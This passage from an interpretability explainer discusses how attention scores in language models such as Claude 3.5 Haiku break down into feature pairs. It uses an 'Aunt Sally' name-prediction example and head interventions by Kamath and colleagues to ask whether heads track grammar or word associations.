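Suppose a head's attention score from "chased" to "dog" is 3.0. If 2.3 of this came from a verb feature paired with a subject feature, the head would be responding to grammar. If most of it came from a "chasing" feature paired with an "animals" feature, the head would be responding to a word association. These numbers are invented because none of the published examples involves a grammatical relation.

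In one of the examples, a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally", and when it reaches "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". This depends partly on heads that attend from the first "Sally" back to "Aunt". A parse tree would also link those two words, so a best-head score would count this as a match. But most of the attention score came from a "first name" feature paired with a feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr". The heads seem to attend to titles specifically here, which is much narrower than tracking a grammatical relation, although they may do other things in other sentences.

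Kamath and colleagues also tested their explanation of the later step, in which the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". When they weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally" in certain heads' score calculations only, the model began to suggest generic aunt names instead. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

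Because other heads can compensate like this, if disabling a single syntax-tracking head does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

The method explains scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the other words' scores. In "The dogs by the gate ...", it may matter more why the verb doesn't attend to "gate". Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lower a competing word's score, so a researcher would have to compare the scores of "dogs" and "gate" by hand. That would be manageable for a small set of heads, such as the three in Pythia 1B, and it could show whether they respond to a filler as such or just to words like "who".
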